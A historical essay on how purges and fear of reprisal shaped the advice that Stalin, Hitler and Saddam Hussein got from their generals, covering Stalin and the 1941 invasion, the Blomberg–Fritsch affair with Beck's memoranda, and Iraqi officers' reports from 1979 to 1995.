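His answer recalls what he said about military intelligence in 1937, when he also assumed that Germany was feeding him lies through his own services. As far as anyone has shown, he was wrong in 1937. In 1941 some of the material was German disinformation, but the warnings of an attack were true. If his suspicion led him both to purge his intelligence officers and to dismiss the 1941 warnings, the attack might have surprised him even without the purge.

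But the purge could have made Stalin's suspicion harder to overcome. An officer who had handled the Berlin source for years could have told him how often the source had been right. The new officers had much shorter records, and Stalin had little reason to trust them more than the men he had shot. We can't know what he would have done if a trusted adviser had disagreed with him, though he did change his mind about Tukhachevsky in 1930 after hearing both sides.

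It seems clear enough that Stalin wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of a conflict with Germany. The German ambassador in Moscow, Count Schulenburg, wrote that he was firmly convinced this was Stalin's aim, in a dispatch reproduced by RHGA, a St Petersburg academy. In March and April 1941 Stalin increased deliveries of goods to Germany. In mid-May, according to Meltyukhov, Moscow let Berlin know that he was willing to come in person to negotiate.

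Meltyukhov argues that these gestures hid Stalin's preparations for his own attack, planned first for 12 June and then for no earlier than 15 July, and that the General Staff had therefore made no plans to repel a German one. He admits that the choice of a new date is only a working hypothesis. Gorodetzky (1989) argued against the idea that Stalin was about to attack, which was then gaining ground in Germany. If Meltyukhov is right, Stalin expected to have several more weeks; otherwise, he expected to keep the peace until Britain fell. Either way, Stalin misjudged when Hitler would attack, and he could have done so without the purge.

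The decision was still poor given the information he had. The reports disagreed about dates, but nobody doubted that German aircraft were photographing Soviet defences, and Stalin knew this from his own border guards. Dispersing and hiding aircraft would have been a small precaution even if he thought an attack unlikely. On 20 June, according to the Presidential Library, the party and the government did order the camouflage of aircraft, runways and airfield buildings. Two days later, the Luftwaffe destroyed about 900 Soviet aircraft on the ground.

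### Caution among the survivors

The silencing effect is easier to see in how officers behaved than in what they reported. Khristoforov draws on the criminal file of General Ionov, who commanded the air force in the Baltic military district. On 19 June the district's commander, General Fyodor Kuznetsov, ordered the air force to prepare for combat, and on 21 June it received its targets. At about three in the morning on 22 June it received an order to take off at once. Kuznetsov cancelled that order half an hour later because he thought the Germans might be staging a provocation, although he already had reports that German aircraft had crossed the border. His aircraft stayed on their airfields, and by Ionov's count the district lost 133 of them that day.

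Ionov was a prisoner explaining a disaster, so he had a motive to blame his superior. But Kuznetsov's caution matches the directive Moscow sent that night, which told the border districts to be ready for a surprise attack and not to give way to provocations. A general who started a war by mistake could expect to be shot, while one who waited was at least following Stalin's policy. Kuznetsov concealed nothing, but the effect was much the same as if he had, because the information he held did not change what his aircraft did.

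Other evidence supports this. Meltyukhov, who is sceptical about most claims of damage, quotes the view that the purge taught commanders not to make major proposals that touched on politics. Zakharov and Sonin cite a study of one military district that found officers less willing to lead after the purge. They also cite research on Soviet wartime personnel records, which found that soldiers from places with more prewar repression were more obedient and showed less initiative. This finding concerns terror against civilians, so it is only indirect evidence of the army purge's effect on officers.

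The strongest evidence for blaming the purge would be a document showing that a general privately expected the German attack of June 1941 but told Stalin the opposite. Golikov's report comes closest, because its evidence was more alarming than its conclusion, but nobody has shown that he disbelieved what he wrote.

### Whether the purge ruined the army

The surprise explains the losses of the first days, but the Germans kept winning until they were within twelve miles of the Kremlin. After Stalin's death the army blamed the purge for the defeats, and Reese thinks it did so partly to escape blame itself.

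His main argument is that the army was expanding faster than it could train officers. It grew from 1.3 million men in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941. It was already short of about 10,000 officers before the purge began, and by March 1940 the shortage had grown to 125,000. In 1938 and 1939 the army commissioned about 158,000 officers, almost half of them junior lieutenants who had trained for six months or less. Before the expansion, young officers had usually spent four years at a military school. A week before the invasion the army had 439,143 officers, half of whom had served for two years or less, and it still needed 67,000 more.

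The purge accounts for only part of this gap. Even if all 24,000 officers whom the army never took back had been serving in March 1940, the army would still have been about 100,000 officers short. Reese adds that nearly a third of the officers who had lost both their party membership and their posts had regained both by mid-1940, and that the authorities had released more than a third of those arrested by the end of 1941.

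He also doubts that the purge removed the best men, and questions why a ruler would aim a purge at his best officers. Some of the ablest officers died and three of Stalin's incompetent friends survived, but Georgy Zhukov, Ivan Konev and Alexander Vasilevsky also survived and later won major battles of the war.

Meltyukhov goes further and says nobody has proved that the purge had catastrophic effects on the army. The men who took over senior commands were experienced officers of the same generation as their predecessors. He quotes a calculation that new appointees with higher military education outnumbered arrested officers with the same education by 45 per cent.

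That calculation isn't very reassuring, because the army was creating new posts as well as filling old ones, so the number of graduates among its commanders could rise while the typical commander became less qualified. Reese's 12.5 per cent has a similar weakness, because it counts lieutenants, whom the army could train in six months, together with generals, who had needed twenty years. Of the 153 men at corps level or above in 1936, at least 131 were dead or in prison by the end of the purge.

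In theory, the loyalty–competence trade-off answers Reese's question about the best officers, but it doesn't show what Stalin did. Zakharov and Sonin collected data on 1,107 men who were generals on the day of the invasion and recorded whom Stalin promoted before May 1945. Each additional year of age lowered a general's chance of promotion by nearly two percentage points. Younger generals also won more of the decorations for command. So in wartime, when he needed results, Stalin favoured the age group he had been most likely to purge in 1937.

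Zakharov and Sonin call this the first systematic evidence that the purge contributed to the defeats of 1941, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. The evidence is suggestive, but younger men may also have been promoted because they had the stamina for a long campaign or because more of them commanded troops at the front. Zakharov and Sonin don't compare units that lost their commanders in the purge with units that kept them, which would be the more direct test.

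Reese writes that the purge and the expansion together crippled the army's leadership, and that propaganda about traitors made soldiers ready to believe that their own commander was a spy. Because the experienced colonels and generals were the people who could have trained the many new lieutenants, Stalin's purge did more damage to an army that was tripling in size than it would have done to one that wasn't growing.

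### How Stalin used his generals during the war

Stalin first responded to the defeats by blaming his commanders, and he had several generals shot on baseless charges of cowardice. By Zhukov's account, he told Stalin at the end of July 1941 that the army should give up Kiev, and lost his post as chief of the General Staff for it. In September the Germans encircled the armies around the city and took several hundred thousand prisoners.

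This time, however, Stalin let the dissenter live. He gave Zhukov other commands and in August 1942 made him deputy supreme commander. That October Stalin also ended political commissars' power to share command with officers and countermand their orders. He let Zhukov and Vasilevsky plan the counter-offensive at Stalingrad, which began in November and trapped a German army.

Stalin did take advice after repeated defeats gave him reason to doubt his own judgement, and it came from generals who had survived the purge and could still argue with him. This makes it a little more plausible that an officer he trusted could have changed his mind in June 1941, though by the autumn of 1942 he had evidence that no adviser could have shown him before the invasion.

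Stalin also brought back some of the officers he had purged. At least 95 generals whom the NKVD had arrested and later released fought in the war. One of them was Konstantin Rokossovsky, who spent more than two years in custody before his release in 1940 and later commanded one of the army groups that encircled the German forces at Stalingrad.

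## Hitler: the removal of the army leadership in 1938

Between 27 January and 4 February 1938 Hitler removed his war minister, his army commander and his foreign minister, without shooting or imprisoning any of them. All three had objected to his war plans three months before. Most of the generals who stayed shared their doubts, which Hitler heard about through the following summer and overruled. In September Britain and France let him have the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, without a war. The sceptics had underestimated how far the two countries would give way, but they were right that Hitler was heading for a general war and that Germany would lose it.

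### The conference of 5 November 1937

According to Hossbach, who wrote up the conference five days later, Hitler asked his listeners to treat his speech as his last will if he died. He argued that 85 million Germans could not live off their own soil and that Britain dominated the sea routes for imported food, so Germany had to take land in Europe by force. It had to do so by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries would by then be catching up in armaments. He would strike sooner if civil strife paralysed the French army or if France went to war with another power. He said Austria and Czechoslovakia would supply food for five to six million people if he could force three million of their inhabitants to leave.

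Besides the objections about France and Italy, Blomberg warned that the Czech fortifications had come to resemble the Maginot Line, France's belt of frontier defences. Fritsch said he had already ordered a study of how to overcome them, and offered to give up his leave. Hitler told him that war was not so close. Fritsch was therefore preparing the attack whose risks he had just described, and nobody at the meeting questioned the conquest itself. Hermann Göring, the air force commander, suggested that in view of Hitler's plans Germany should wind up its military operations in Spain. Hitler accepted this advice, which did not challenge his forecast, but wanted to choose the moment himself.

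Wright and Stafford write in *A Blueprint for World War?* that the commanders themselves pressed for the November 1937 conference because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament. If so, Hitler did not call it to find out which of them would follow him into a war, and it is harder to see the conference as the first step in a plan to dismiss them.

### How Blomberg and Fritsch fell

Blomberg married on 12 January 1938, with Hitler and Göring as his witnesses. Within days the Berlin police found that the bride had a criminal record and had posed for pornographic photographs. Hitler told Blomberg to have the marriage annulled, but Blomberg refused and resigned on 27 January.

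The case against Fritsch rested on a file that Reinhard Heydrich, deputy to the SS chief Heinrich Himmler, had put together in 1936. Hitler had rejected it then and told Heydrich to destroy it. The file actually concerned a cavalry captain called von Frisch, and the main witness was a professional blackmailer. Fritsch resigned on 4 February. A court of officers acquitted him on 18 March, but Hitler did not restore him to command of the army, and instead made him honorary colonel of an artillery regiment.

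On the day Fritsch left office, Hitler issued a decree taking direct command of all the armed forces. He abolished the War Ministry and turned one of its departments into a new High Command of the Armed Forces, the OKW, under General Wilhelm Keitel. Walther von Brauchitsch took over the army. Hitler also dismissed or transferred sixty high-ranking men in the same reorganisation (German History in Documents and Images). The prosecution read the decree out at Nuremberg in 1946 and called the OKW Hitler's personal staff (transcript on PHDN, 1946).

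### Whether Hitler planned it

German History in Documents and Images holds that Hitler had decided to rid himself of the sceptics and used the scandals as pretexts. For half a century most historians blamed an intrigue by Himmler, Göring and the secret police, an account that Karl-Heinz Janssen and Fritz Tobias attacked in a 1994 book. Part of the dispute is about when Hitler received the files on Blomberg's wife and on Fritsch. In the older account, Göring brought him both on the evening of 24 January. Janssen and Tobias, like Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw, think Göring brought only the file on Blomberg's wife and that the one on Fritsch arrived at about two in the morning. If Göring brought both, somebody had prepared to move against both men at once, but if the second file came later, somebody probably went looking for it once Blomberg was finished.

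Hitler's behaviour over Blomberg also suggests that he had not planned the removals. He would hardly have stood witness at a wedding that he meant to use as a scandal, and Blomberg might have kept his post if he had given up his wife. But Hitler did not reinstate Fritsch after his acquittal, which suggests that the accusation was not the real reason for removing him. In a proclamation of December 1941, reprinted in the New York Times' *The Announcement of the Assumption of the Direct Command by Adolph Hitler* (1941), Hitler said he had taken command in February 1938 because the forces needed to be in one hand for the coming struggle. The proclamation was propaganda, but it fits what he did. He probably did not create the opportunity, but he used it to remove men he had come to distrust. Fritsch's removal was a purge on any of these accounts, but it is doubtful whether Blomberg's was.

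### Beck's memoranda

Ludwig Beck remained chief of the General Staff after the changes of February, and he continued to speak out. Krausnick (1955), in *Vorgeschichte und Beginn des militärischen Widerstandes gegen Hitler* (*The Origins and Beginning of Military Resistance to Hitler*), quotes at length from the papers Beck gave Brauchitsch that summer.

On 5 May Beck argued that British opinion had hardened since Germany annexed Austria in March, and that Britain and France would act together even if they could restore Czechoslovakia only after a long war, which Germany could not sustain. He thought a settlement was possible if Britain could tolerate its terms.

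On 21 May false reports of German troop movements led Britain and France to warn Berlin, and the foreign press wrote that Hitler had backed down. A week later he told officers and officials that he would soon eliminate Czechoslovakia. Beck answered the next day that Germany could win the campaign against the Czechs but would lose the war. He also complained that the supreme command had no regular professional advice.

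In his directive of 30 May, Hitler declared his "unalterable" decision to smash Czechoslovakia. Its drafters had not consulted Beck, the army's chief of staff, who refused in a paper of 3 June to let the General Staff share responsibility for it. So the February purge had damaged the advice Hitler got in a way that did not depend on fear. In November 1937 the army's commander had heard Hitler explain his plans in person. By the following May the OKW was drafting the plans, and Beck could only comment afterwards.

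Beck's longest paper, of 16 July, predicted that an attack would bring in the western powers at once and end in a general catastrophe for Germany. He had planned to end it by asking to be relieved of his post if Hitler did not change his mind, but in the final version he instead asked Brauchitsch to rally the generals. In person, he urged that they all resign together if Hitler persisted. He told Brauchitsch that a soldier's obedience ends where his knowledge, conscience and responsibility forbid him to carry out an order.

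Brauchitsch called the senior generals to Berlin on 4 August. One general remembered Beck reading out the July paper, while another remembered Brauchitsch reading it. General Wilhelm Adam, who was to command in the west, gave a very bleak account of the defences there. Almost every general then said that the people and the troops were against a war and that the army was not ready for a world war. Only Walter von Reichenau and Ernst Busch disagreed, arguing that soldiers must obey.

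Beck had written a speech for Brauchitsch that would have bound everyone present to follow him in refusing. Brauchitsch did not deliver it, but he sent Beck's July paper to Hitler through an adjutant. Hitler denied that Beck had any right to make political judgements, and told Brauchitsch in an angry exchange that he alone knew what he had to do.

Much of this comes from what the generals said after the war, when it was in their interest to say they had opposed Hitler. But General Alfred Jodl, the OKW's operations chief, who had no sympathy for the doubters, complained in his diary that August about the despondent mood in the General Staff. He wrote that "in the end they do not believe in the genius of the Führer", in a passage the prosecution read out at Nuremberg (PHDN has the transcript).

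### Why nobody refused

Hitler tried to win the generals over. On 10 August he invited their chiefs of staff to his mountain house, without their commanders, and talked for almost three hours. When someone quoted Adam's opinion that the western fortifications could hold for three weeks at most, he angrily replied that they would hold for three years. On 15 August he showed the senior generals a staged assault on bunkers to answer doubts about breaking the Czech line, doubts he had accepted in May. He then told them that neither France nor Britain would fight. One listener recalled that the speech worked for a moment, but that as soon as it was over, the worry about what would happen if they did fight came back.

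Hitler treated technical objections as problems to solve and political objections as insolence. His generals still told him their objections in the summer of 1938, so the removals had done little to silence them by then.

The purge did more to weaken the generals' power to refuse. They had seen in February how quickly Hitler could remove a commander, and they could all imagine a worse one taking over. After the meeting of 4 August, Gerd von Rundstedt asked Brauchitsch to avoid another crisis in the army's leadership, probably because he feared that Reichenau would replace him. An officer of the army high command told the British military attaché that Brauchitsch could resist only up to a point, or the army would end up under a Himmler. By mid-September, according to Jodl's diary, Brauchitsch had asked his commanding generals for support and said he no longer had any influence over Hitler.

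Krausnick doubts that Hitler would have risked an open conflict if the generals had stood together against an unpopular war. That is possible, but the generals needed a commander willing to lead them, and the purge may not have removed one. Fritsch had left quietly in February, although some officers wanted the army to act on his behalf. A united refusal would also have failed if enough ambitious men had taken the vacant posts.

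Beck resigned on 18 August and later said that Brauchitsch had left him in the lurch. Brauchitsch went on preparing the attack. According to a conference note elsewhere in the PHDN transcript, he reported that his field troops would be in position on 28 September and asked to be told the invasion date by noon on 27 September.

### What Beck opposed

In his paper of 29 May, Beck agreed with Hitler that Germany needed more living space, called Czechoslovakia in its existing form "unbearable", and accepted that Germany might have to remove it by war. The historians Klaus-Jürgen Müller and Nicholas Reynolds conclude from such passages that he shared some of Hitler's aims and objected mainly to the timing, the method and his own exclusion from the decision.

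Hoffmann (1981), in *Ludwig Beck*, calls it absurd to speak of aggressive plans on Beck's part. He thinks Beck paid lip service to the aims because a flat rejection would have ended his chances of being heard, and he points out that the consequences Beck predicted always ruled out the war. In his notes on the November conference, Beck had written that Germany could solve its problem of space without fighting, by taking in Austria and the Sudetenland. Hoffmann also cites a note that Beck is supposed to have added to his July paper after resigning, refusing to approve any war for "the National Socialist adventurers". It is the plainest statement of principle we have from him, but it comes from the memoirs of another general, who said Beck's adjutant had shown him the sheet.

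Beck's moral objections were real, and the slogans he drafted for the generals' action included peace with the churches, free speech and the return of law. But he wanted the action to appear to support Hitler against the party bosses, and he accepted that the army might have to fight the SS in Berlin. Two naval officers wrote papers with similar warnings that July. One, Hellmuth Heye, blamed part of the world's hostility on the regime's treatment of the churches and the Jews, but he proposed putting that treatment into fixed legal forms.

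Hoffmann and Müller both interpret Beck as wanting Austria and the Sudetenland for Germany. By October 1938 Hitler had gained both without a war. An officer who shared Beck's aims and had objected only to the danger of war now had very little reason to oppose Hitler's policy.

### The plot that depended on a war

Some of the sceptics tried to get help from abroad. On 18 August Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative landowner in touch with Beck, travelled to London. He said that Hitler was set on war, that all the generals he knew were against it, and that they could not stop it unless Britain made clear that it would fight. Winston Churchill, then out of office, gave him a letter predicting a world war. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, thought he had to discount Kleist's claims because Kleist was a bitter enemy of Hitler, and compared him to the exiled followers of the Stuart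 kings at the French court.

On 6 September the German foreign ministry sent a collection of warnings to Nuremberg, where the Nazi party held its rally. The collection included an extract from Churchill's letter, which Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, is said to have used when he briefed Hitler. If he did, Hitler disregarded a foreign warning as well as his generals' warnings.

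Franz Halder, Beck's successor, meanwhile discussed a coup with Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin military district, and Hans Oster of military intelligence. They planned to seize the Reich Chancellery if Hitler ordered the attack on Czechoslovakia. Most of the evidence comes from survivors, including Halder, who had to defend his record before a denazification court in 1948, so it is hard to say how close they were to acting. The plan depended on soldiers and civilians dreading an imminent war. When Hitler accepted a conference at Munich at the end of September, the plotters lost the justification for a coup that they would have given the troops.

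### How good the forecasts were

The sceptics made several predictions, and some of them nobody ever tested.

| Forecast | Whose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A war between Italy and the western powers was not near | Neurath, November 1937 | Right |
| Britain and France would not fight for Czechoslovakia | Hitler, November 1937 to September 1938 | Right about a negotiated surrender, untested for an invasion |
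| An attack on Czechoslovakia would bring both in at once | Beck, May to July 1938 | Untested, because Hitler did not attack |
| Britain would accept only a limited settlement | Beck, May 1938 | Wrong about the limit |
| The western defences would hold for three weeks at most | Adam, August 1938 | Untested, because France did not attack in force |
| Germany could beat the Czechs but would lose the wider war | Beck, May 1938 | Right about the war, which Germany lost in 1945 |
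| The powers would unite against Germany as they had against Napoleon, perhaps with Russia and America | Heye, July 1938 | Right by December 1941 |

Beck clearly overestimated the western powers' readiness to fight, but Hitler did not foresee the Munich agreement either. In January 1939 he told the Hungarian foreign minister that six months earlier he would not have thought it possible for Czechoslovakia's friends to hand it to him. He had wanted to destroy the country in a short war, and he complained to Polish diplomats that Chamberlain's mediation had diverted him from that plan.

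Krausnick is sure that an invasion in late September would have started the European war that Beck feared, because the western governments hardened their position after Hitler raised his demands at his second meeting with Chamberlain. Krausnick wrote in 1955, as West Germany was founding a new army, and he plainly sides with Beck. But Hitler's conduct gives Krausnick's view some support. In a draft directive of June 1938, Hitler had promised to attack only if firmly convinced that France would not march. By the end of September he had much less reason to believe this, and he settled for a conference. Given what Hitler could have known that summer, his confidence was poorly founded, even though the result was a triumph.

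### What success did to the sceptics' advice

Suppose an adviser objects to any gamble with a 30 per cent chance of ruin, and the ruler takes four such gambles anyway. The chance that all four succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent, so about one in four such rulers would see none of the warnings come true. A fifth gamble would still carry a 30 per cent chance of ruin, but the four successes would look like good evidence that the adviser is a coward.

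In a draft directive on Czechoslovakia in June 1938, Hitler cited Austria and the Rhineland, which his troops had entered in 1936, as models. He took the Sudetenland that autumn and Prague in March 1939. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that the western leaders he had seen at Munich were little worms. He invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

That was the general war Beck had predicted, but nobody gave him credit for it, because Germany beat Poland in five weeks and France in six. In the autumn of 1939, Halder and Brauchitsch had resisted attacking France, but their fears proved wrong, at least for the plan Germany eventually used. Because of these victories, Hitler and the generals themselves came to distrust the generals' caution.

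The planning of the invasion of the Soviet Union shows both effects. Hitler's directive of December 1940 committed Germany to the war on two fronts that cautious officers had wanted to avoid. On 28 January 1941 Halder wrote in his diary that the purpose of the operation was unclear, since it would not hurt Britain or do much for Germany's economy. Six days later he and Brauchitsch presented the army's plan to Hitler, and neither pressed the point. A gap like this between an officer's private record and his report would be evidence of a silencing effect. In 1938 Beck had put such doubts in writing and sent them to his superiors.

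Halder's silence does not fully explain the mistake, because he shared much of the optimism. In May 1941 he noted a report from the German embassy in Moscow that Soviet officers were very poor and that the army would need twenty years to recover its old standard. Stalin's purge thus helped persuade the German staff that the Red Army was weak. On 11 August, seven weeks into the invasion, Halder admitted in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360.

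The German weekly Jungle World goes further, claiming that Halder would have preferred to attack the Soviet Union as early as autumn 1940. That fits badly with his doubts the following January, though army planners did study an eastern campaign in the summer of 1940. Either way, frank advice from Halder would have removed only part of the error, because he could have told Hitler that the war had no clear purpose but not about the 160 divisions his own staff had missed.

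### The dismissals of 1941 and 1942

Brauchitsch left his post in December 1941, after the offensive against Moscow had failed. Hitler made himself commander of the army, so there was no longer a separate commander whose job was to tell him that the army could not go on. He also dismissed several field commanders that winter over retreats.

Halder remained chief of the General Staff until September 1942, when Hitler dismissed him after weeks of quarrelling over the campaign in southern Russia. Halder recorded in his diary that Hitler spoke of the need to educate the General Staff in fanatical faith. Jodl had complained of the lack of such faith in 1938, and Hitler now required it of the chief of staff.

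These men lost their jobs over how to fight the war, after a defeat or during a failing campaign. They had stopped arguing against the war itself long before. Hitler concluded that his officers had failed him. Stalin, whose armies had also failed, gave his generals more freedom that same autumn and began to rely on officers who had contradicted him.

### A purge without mass killing

The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's 1938 report *Hitler Takes Military Command in Drastic Shake up of Army Government* called the shake-up bloodless, in contrast to the "blood purge" of June 1934, when the SS murdered Nazi rivals and other opponents. *Time* made the same comparison.

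The generals had not forgotten that the dead of June 1934 included two of their own, Kurt von Schleicher and Ferdinand von Bredow. As Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte (1955) recounts, the army obtained little more than a declaration, eight months later, that the affair had not touched the two men's personal honour. The 1938 removals therefore had some threat of death behind them. But the effect of removing dissent is much easier to isolate here than in the Soviet case. Stalin killed so many senior officers that it is hard to separate the loss of their objections from the loss of their skill and the terror of the survivors. The German army kept nearly all its skill, as its campaigns of 1939 and 1940 showed, and its generals still spoke frankly to one another in August 1938. Hitler needed only to replace the men in a few posts where a refusal could have mattered, and to move the planning to a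 staff of his own.

Removing the generals through scandal also made it harder for other officers to resist than shooting them would have. To defend Blomberg, officers had to defend a marriage that broke the code he had set for them. Fritsch's friends spent six weeks clearing his name. By the time the court acquitted him, German troops had marched into Austria without a fight, and hardly anyone in the army wanted to reopen the question of who commanded it.

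## Saddam Hussein: advisers who were afraid to report bad news

Few of Saddam Hussein's generals dared to tell him that his plans were too dangerous, the way Hitler's generals still could in 1938. After an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam in 2003, many of his generals explained why to American interviewers. He had killed rivals and officials throughout his rule, and his officers misled him about the state of his army until it collapsed. Fear explains much of his ignorance of his own forces, but less of his misjudgement of the United States, because he had formed that view himself and kept it when people contradicted him.

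### Tapes from before the defeat, interviews from after it

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes in 2003 along with his government's papers. The main study of this material on the 2003 war is the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), which a small team under Kevin Woods wrote for the American military. The team used nearly 700 of the archive's almost 600,000 files, and chose them to explain Iraq's defeat.

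In November 2003 the team also interviewed ministers and commanders, many of them prisoners. A prisoner may want to please his captors, and a defeated general has good reason to blame a ruler who can't answer back. Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", had an impressive memory but didn't recall his own actions well. The team trusted Raad Hamdani, a corps commander in the Republican Guard, Saddam's elite troops, and talked with him for more than twenty hours. But Hamdani is the frank officer in several of his own stories, some of which seem to have no other witness. For most of the others, the team relied on American government experts to judge their truthfulness. Some of the most vivid testimony comes from intelligence reports whose originals are still classified, so outside historians can't check it.

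Hindsight can't have coloured the tapes, but they have a different weakness. A frightened minister who agrees with the president sounds much like one who is convinced, and translation makes the two even harder to tell apart. Chardell (2023), who used such transcripts for *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, calls the English versions poor and says that the original Arabic is mostly missing.

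### The killings of 1979 and 1982

In July 1979, soon after becoming president, Saddam called the leaders of the ruling Ba'ath party to a meeting and had it filmed. He smoked a cigar while officials announced that they had discovered a plot and read out the names of 66 men, who then had to leave the hall. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, Saddam had all 66 executed, and by one account the men who replaced them made up the firing squads. Tariq Aziz, later the foreign minister, also told interrogators that Saddam "executed them all", which Aziz thought unnecessary. Other histories commonly say that officials named 68 men, of whom 22 were condemned to death and most of the rest went to prison. The men were accused of conspiracy, so this was a purge of suspected rivals rather than dissenters.

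Saddam may have executed his health minister in 1982 for giving him advice. Iraq was doing badly in the war Saddam had started against Iran two years earlier, and he asked his ministers to speak candidly. The health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. Saddam had him taken away at once, and the next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. The other ministers then all insisted that Saddam stay.

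A former head of Iraq's weapons industry, who was related to the dead minister, gave this version to American interrogators in 2004. In another version, the regime executed the minister for importing a medicine that had killed patients, not for dissent. Even if the story of the candid minister was false, it could have made officials who heard it hesitate when Saddam asked for frank advice.

Officers had also heard of a brigadier who spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. Aziz recalled that when a commander disappeared, nobody asked what had happened to him.

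### Looser control and better fighting, 1986–88

Saddam eased his grip on the army late in the war with Iran, so we can compare how the same army fought under the same ruler when he interfered less. In February 1986 Iranian troops captured the Fao peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Hamdani wrote in his memoirs that at least 51,000 Iraqis died in the battle. In April 1988 the Iraqi army retook the peninsula in less than two days, and it kept winning until Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer.

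Talmadge (2013) points out in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that the Iraqi army's improvement is a puzzle for anyone who thinks a personal dictatorship must have a bad army. She attributes it to a change in what Saddam thought was threatening him. An article in War on the Rocks applies her framework, which covers promotion, training, command and the handling of information, to the Iraqi army of 1980. A ruler who mainly fears a coup promotes relatives, limits exercises, insists on approving small troop movements himself and keeps commanders from talking to one another. With this coup-proofing in place, Iraq's army couldn't win the war Saddam started that year.

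After Iraq lost Fao, an Iranian victory was probably a more immediate danger to Saddam than his own generals were, so he had a reason to let them plan and train. Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* that the way a regime runs its military can change as the threats to it change.

The comparison is useful because the ruler and the enemy stayed the same, but several other things changed at about the same time. Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War* reports that Iraq conscripted about 30,000 men a year until 1985, less than a quarter of an annual cohort of around 135,000, and roughly 70,000 a year afterwards, about half of the cohort. The army was also buying modern equipment on credit. Iraqi troops used nerve gas in the offensives of 1988, the United States gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions, and Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of war.

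A US Army study by the Strategic Studies Institute attributes Iraq's rise to a series of escalating steps it needed to take to hold off Iran, including mobilising a diverse population. IDA (2015), an American defence research institute, rates the Iraqi army lower than Talmadge does. It finds that military professionalism was rarely evident, and that until the end of the war Saddam measured his army's effectiveness partly by its casualties. It also thinks the length of the war forced both sides to learn. But IDA judges that initiative and professionalism mattered more on the battlefield than "mere muscle and technology", which supports Talmadge against the view that Iraq simply bought its victories.

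Comparing Iraqi units would help separate these explanations. If gas and tanks explain the improvement, units that had them should have improved even when Saddam tightly controlled their commanders. If looser control mattered, equally well-equipped units should have fought better where commanders had more freedom. Extra men and weapons are of little use to an army that isn't allowed to train with them, so the added forces and the looser control were probably both necessary.

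The victories are also better evidence that Saddam used his generals' skill than that he took their advice. Like Stalin in 1942, he gave his generals more freedom over how to fight. That doesn't show that anyone told him the war itself was a mistake, or that he would have listened. General Nizar al-Khazraji was chief of staff during the victories of 1988, but two years later Saddam decided to invade Kuwait without consulting him.

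### The decision to invade Kuwait

According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, Saddam consulted only his son-in-law about the invasion. This was Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries. Kamel fled Iraq in 1995 and complained, in a statement that Radtke quotes, that Saddam's ministers and advisers were "not chosen for their competence". (Saddam had consulted nobody when he decided to attack Iran, which he did while staying at a holiday resort.)

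On a recording that the archive dates to before August 1990, Saddam discusses the occupation of Kuwait with officials. He plans to give each Iraqi tribe an area to capture and plunder, and tells the security services to kill rebels and their children. A minister asks what to do about a rebel's younger brothers and sisters, who might one day take revenge, and Saddam says to kill them all. If the date is right, the circle of officials who knew his plans in advance may have been wider than it seemed, and some were helping to work out the details. The minister was willing to raise a difficulty about how to hold Kuwait, but he wasn't questioning whether to take it.

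The archive's title for the tape also mentions the American position, so the subject came up, but a professional assessment of it seems to be missing. In the autumn of 1990 Saddam told his closest advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press, because analysis was "my specialty". He had done the same with Iran. A panel summary published by the Washington Institute describes him as his own analyst, who received only raw information and often badly misunderstood American and Iranian policy.

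After the invasion, Khazraji wrote in two reports that war with the United States was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose it, because its army was exhausted and far behind in technology. The high command discussed the reports on 18 September, nearly seven weeks after Iraqi troops entered Kuwait. Saddam became angry and ended the meeting, and later dismissed Khazraji before the fighting began. By Khazraji's account, the bad news reached Saddam almost four months before 15 January 1991, the deadline for Iraq to withdraw. An Iraqi brigadier recalled that no senior officer dared to propose a withdrawal before that date, because it would imply that the invasion had been a mistake.

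Saddam excluded Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, so he ordered the invasion without information he needed. But he refused to withdraw even after he heard it. The other generals' silence after Khazraji's dismissal could still have done harm, because Saddam would have found it harder to blame the warning on one man's timidity if a second and third general had repeated it.

Chardell gives a reason to doubt that bolder advisers would have prevented the invasion. Saddam and his inner circle had been debating since late 1989 what the end of the Cold War meant for the Middle East, and he aired his conclusions at an Arab summit in Amman in February 1990. He sincerely feared that the United States and Israel would use their new freedom to destabilise his regime. Kuwait was pumping more oil than Iraq thought it should, and by that summer the Iraqi leadership had concluded that Kuwait's royal family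 was part of an American plot against Iraq. If this is right, Saddam's advisers did discuss the supposed threat with him and shared his mistake, so an adviser would have had to doubt the plot before he could talk Saddam out of the war.

In April 1990 Saddam told Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, that Iraq was ready to fight the United States and would drive it out of the region. Arafat, who as a foreign visitor had less to fear than Saddam's advisers, pointed out how quickly the Americans had just overthrown the government of Panama. Saddam replied that Panama was nothing compared with Iraq.

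### How the army learned to lie

Some officers still objected to Saddam's plans after the defeat of 1991. In October 1994 his younger son Qusay told senior officers of the Republican Guard that Saddam had decided to invade Kuwait again. The Guard's commander promised an easy victory, but several division commanders gently said that their troops were not ready to fight the Americans. Saddam told them that war was a spiritual battle and they were wrong to count losses. He considered imprisoning the leading doubter but only warned him, again, to read less. Saddam pulled back after the United States saw the Iraqi build-up and rushed troops to Kuwait.

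On 23 December 1995 Hamdani told a military conference that Iraq could no longer protect a heavy army from American aircraft and should change to light infantry and guerrilla war. Saddam angrily answered that if Hamdani were right, the officers in the room would all be dead. By Hamdani's account, other speakers had planned to say something similar but changed their reports. The air force had prepared a study concluding that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training, but about two days after the conference it told Saddam that its capability would grow. Hamdani says everyone began lying around this time.

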